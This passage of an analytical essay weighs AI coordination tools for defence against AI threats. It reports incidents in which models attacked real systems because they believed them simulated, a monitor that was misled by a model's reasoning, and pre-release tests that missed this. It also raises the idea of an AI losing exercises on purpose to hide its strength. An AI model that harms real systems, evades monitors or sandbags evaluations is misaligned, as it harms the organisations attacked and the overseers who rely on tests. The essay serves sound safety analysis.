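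None of the models behaved like the adversary in the proposal either. Anthropic found that in each of its four incidents, a single copy worked on its assigned task for between 10 and 34 hours. It found no coordination between agents, no aims beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. According to Sabin, Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. An AI that chose its own targets and kept up a campaign for months against organised resistance would be much more dangerous. But the incidents show that general-purpose models can already get into some real systems, one of the abilities such a campaign would need.

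#### What the incidents imply about trust

The incidents are better evidence of how long it takes to establish that an AI is trustworthy. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

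To test this, the researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems, tested on the incident afterwards, would also have missed it, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

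Newer models did better in one simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic needed weeks to reach these conclusions about its own models, even with full access to their records and internal activity. It also agreed to an independent inquiry by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which will run for an initial eight weeks. Rival states would have to judge a coordinator built by one of them or by a company in one of them. The year of testing in the invented timeline may be too short.

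The incidents also illustrate the defenders' handicap on a small scale. A Claude model got onto the internet during a test in January, and Gemini did so in May. Irregular told Sabin that the relevant laboratories learned of the problem only in late July, and Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. A source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. They could have settled these without a superhuman negotiator. A shared list of faults in test environments, with a rule that everyone report new ones within a day, might have prevented some of the later cases.

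### How far the tools have got

Forethought assessed how achievable various coordination tools were about two years after the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator that drafts statements for groups.

| Task | Forethought's assessment |
|---|---|
| Helping a group find common ground | Fairly feasible |
| Introducing possible partners | Technically within reach, but privacy is a hard problem |
| Negotiating on members' behalf | Possible at low stakes, but the security for high stakes does not exist |
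| Settling disputes | Basic versions possible, but not with provable fairness |
| Checking compliance confidentially | Difficult, because the useful versions need very high reliability |

The most feasible tools, near the top, help people talk, but members of a defensive coalition also need to rely on each other, which is what the less feasible tools near the bottom help with. Extra computing power did least to solve the problems of enforcement and private information, so these less feasible tools are the ones that would remove most of the coalition's handicap.

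Models have improved since the assessment, which weakens its doubts about their judgement. Its doubts about security and provable fairness have weakened less, because a more capable model is not necessarily harder to hack or easier to inspect. The intrusions of 2026 give members more reason to insist on security and provable fairness.

Some coordination tools are already in use. Forethought mentions a service called Chord that facilitates group discussions, and the public website described earlier lets AI delegates deliberate for their users. Neither requires an organisation to hand over secrets or carry out a plan that harms its own interests, so their success would be only weak evidence that a defence coordinator is close.

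Forethought recommends starting where mistakes do little harm, with questions as minor as an office's temperature. It also suggests having an AI arbitrator decide real disputes alongside human arbitrators, whose rulings remain binding, and comparing the results. The harbour's organisations could test the coordinator in the same way by having it draft a patrol schedule every day for a year while people continued to make the real one. Members would gather evidence about its judgement and train their staff, but they would learn little about how it behaves when it holds real power.

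On the evidence from 2026, simple tools for sharing warnings, scheduling patrols and drafting agreements have a good chance of arriving before the threat, because they already exist in some form and coalition members can check much of what they produce. A coordinator that holds rival states' secrets and enforces their agreements will probably arrive after the threat unless AI progress slows or those states start preparing well before the coordinator is ready.

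### Signs of which side is ahead

Future incidents would suggest that the threat date is close if, unlike in 2026, several copies of a model divided the work of an intrusion, pursued an aim that nobody had assigned or hid what they had done. So would incidents in which models, also unlike in 2026, succeeded against well-defended targets with their normal safeguards switched on. An increase in the number of incidents would be less informative, because laboratories might simply be searching their records more thoroughly.

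One useful measure for the defenders is how long a warning takes to reach everyone who needs it. If news of the next fault in a test environment reached every laboratory within days, rather than months as in 2026, that would be progress, even if no AI had helped.

Another measure is how long independent inspectors need to judge a model compared with how soon a newer one replaces it. If judging takes longer, coalition members must choose between an outdated coordinator and an untested one.

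Members would show that they had adopted a coordinator by what they allowed it to do. A court might enforce an AI arbitrator's ruling, or a state might admit an AI inspector to a sensitive site. Organisations might keep to a recommended plan even in a month when it left them worse off. This last sign would be especially valuable evidence, given how people treated their AI advisers in the bargaining experiments.

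Repeated exercises could estimate both dates more directly. Each year, the strongest available AI attacker would face the same coalition with and without its coordinator. Suppose the attacker won 20% of the exercises without the coordinator in the first year and 35% in the second. If the trend continued, it would win half in the third year, and members could compare that date with their adoption plans. The exercises with the coordinator would show how much it could delay that date. However, an AI might lose on purpose to conceal its strength, so a low win rate would be reassuring only if inspectors could tell whether the attacker had been trying.
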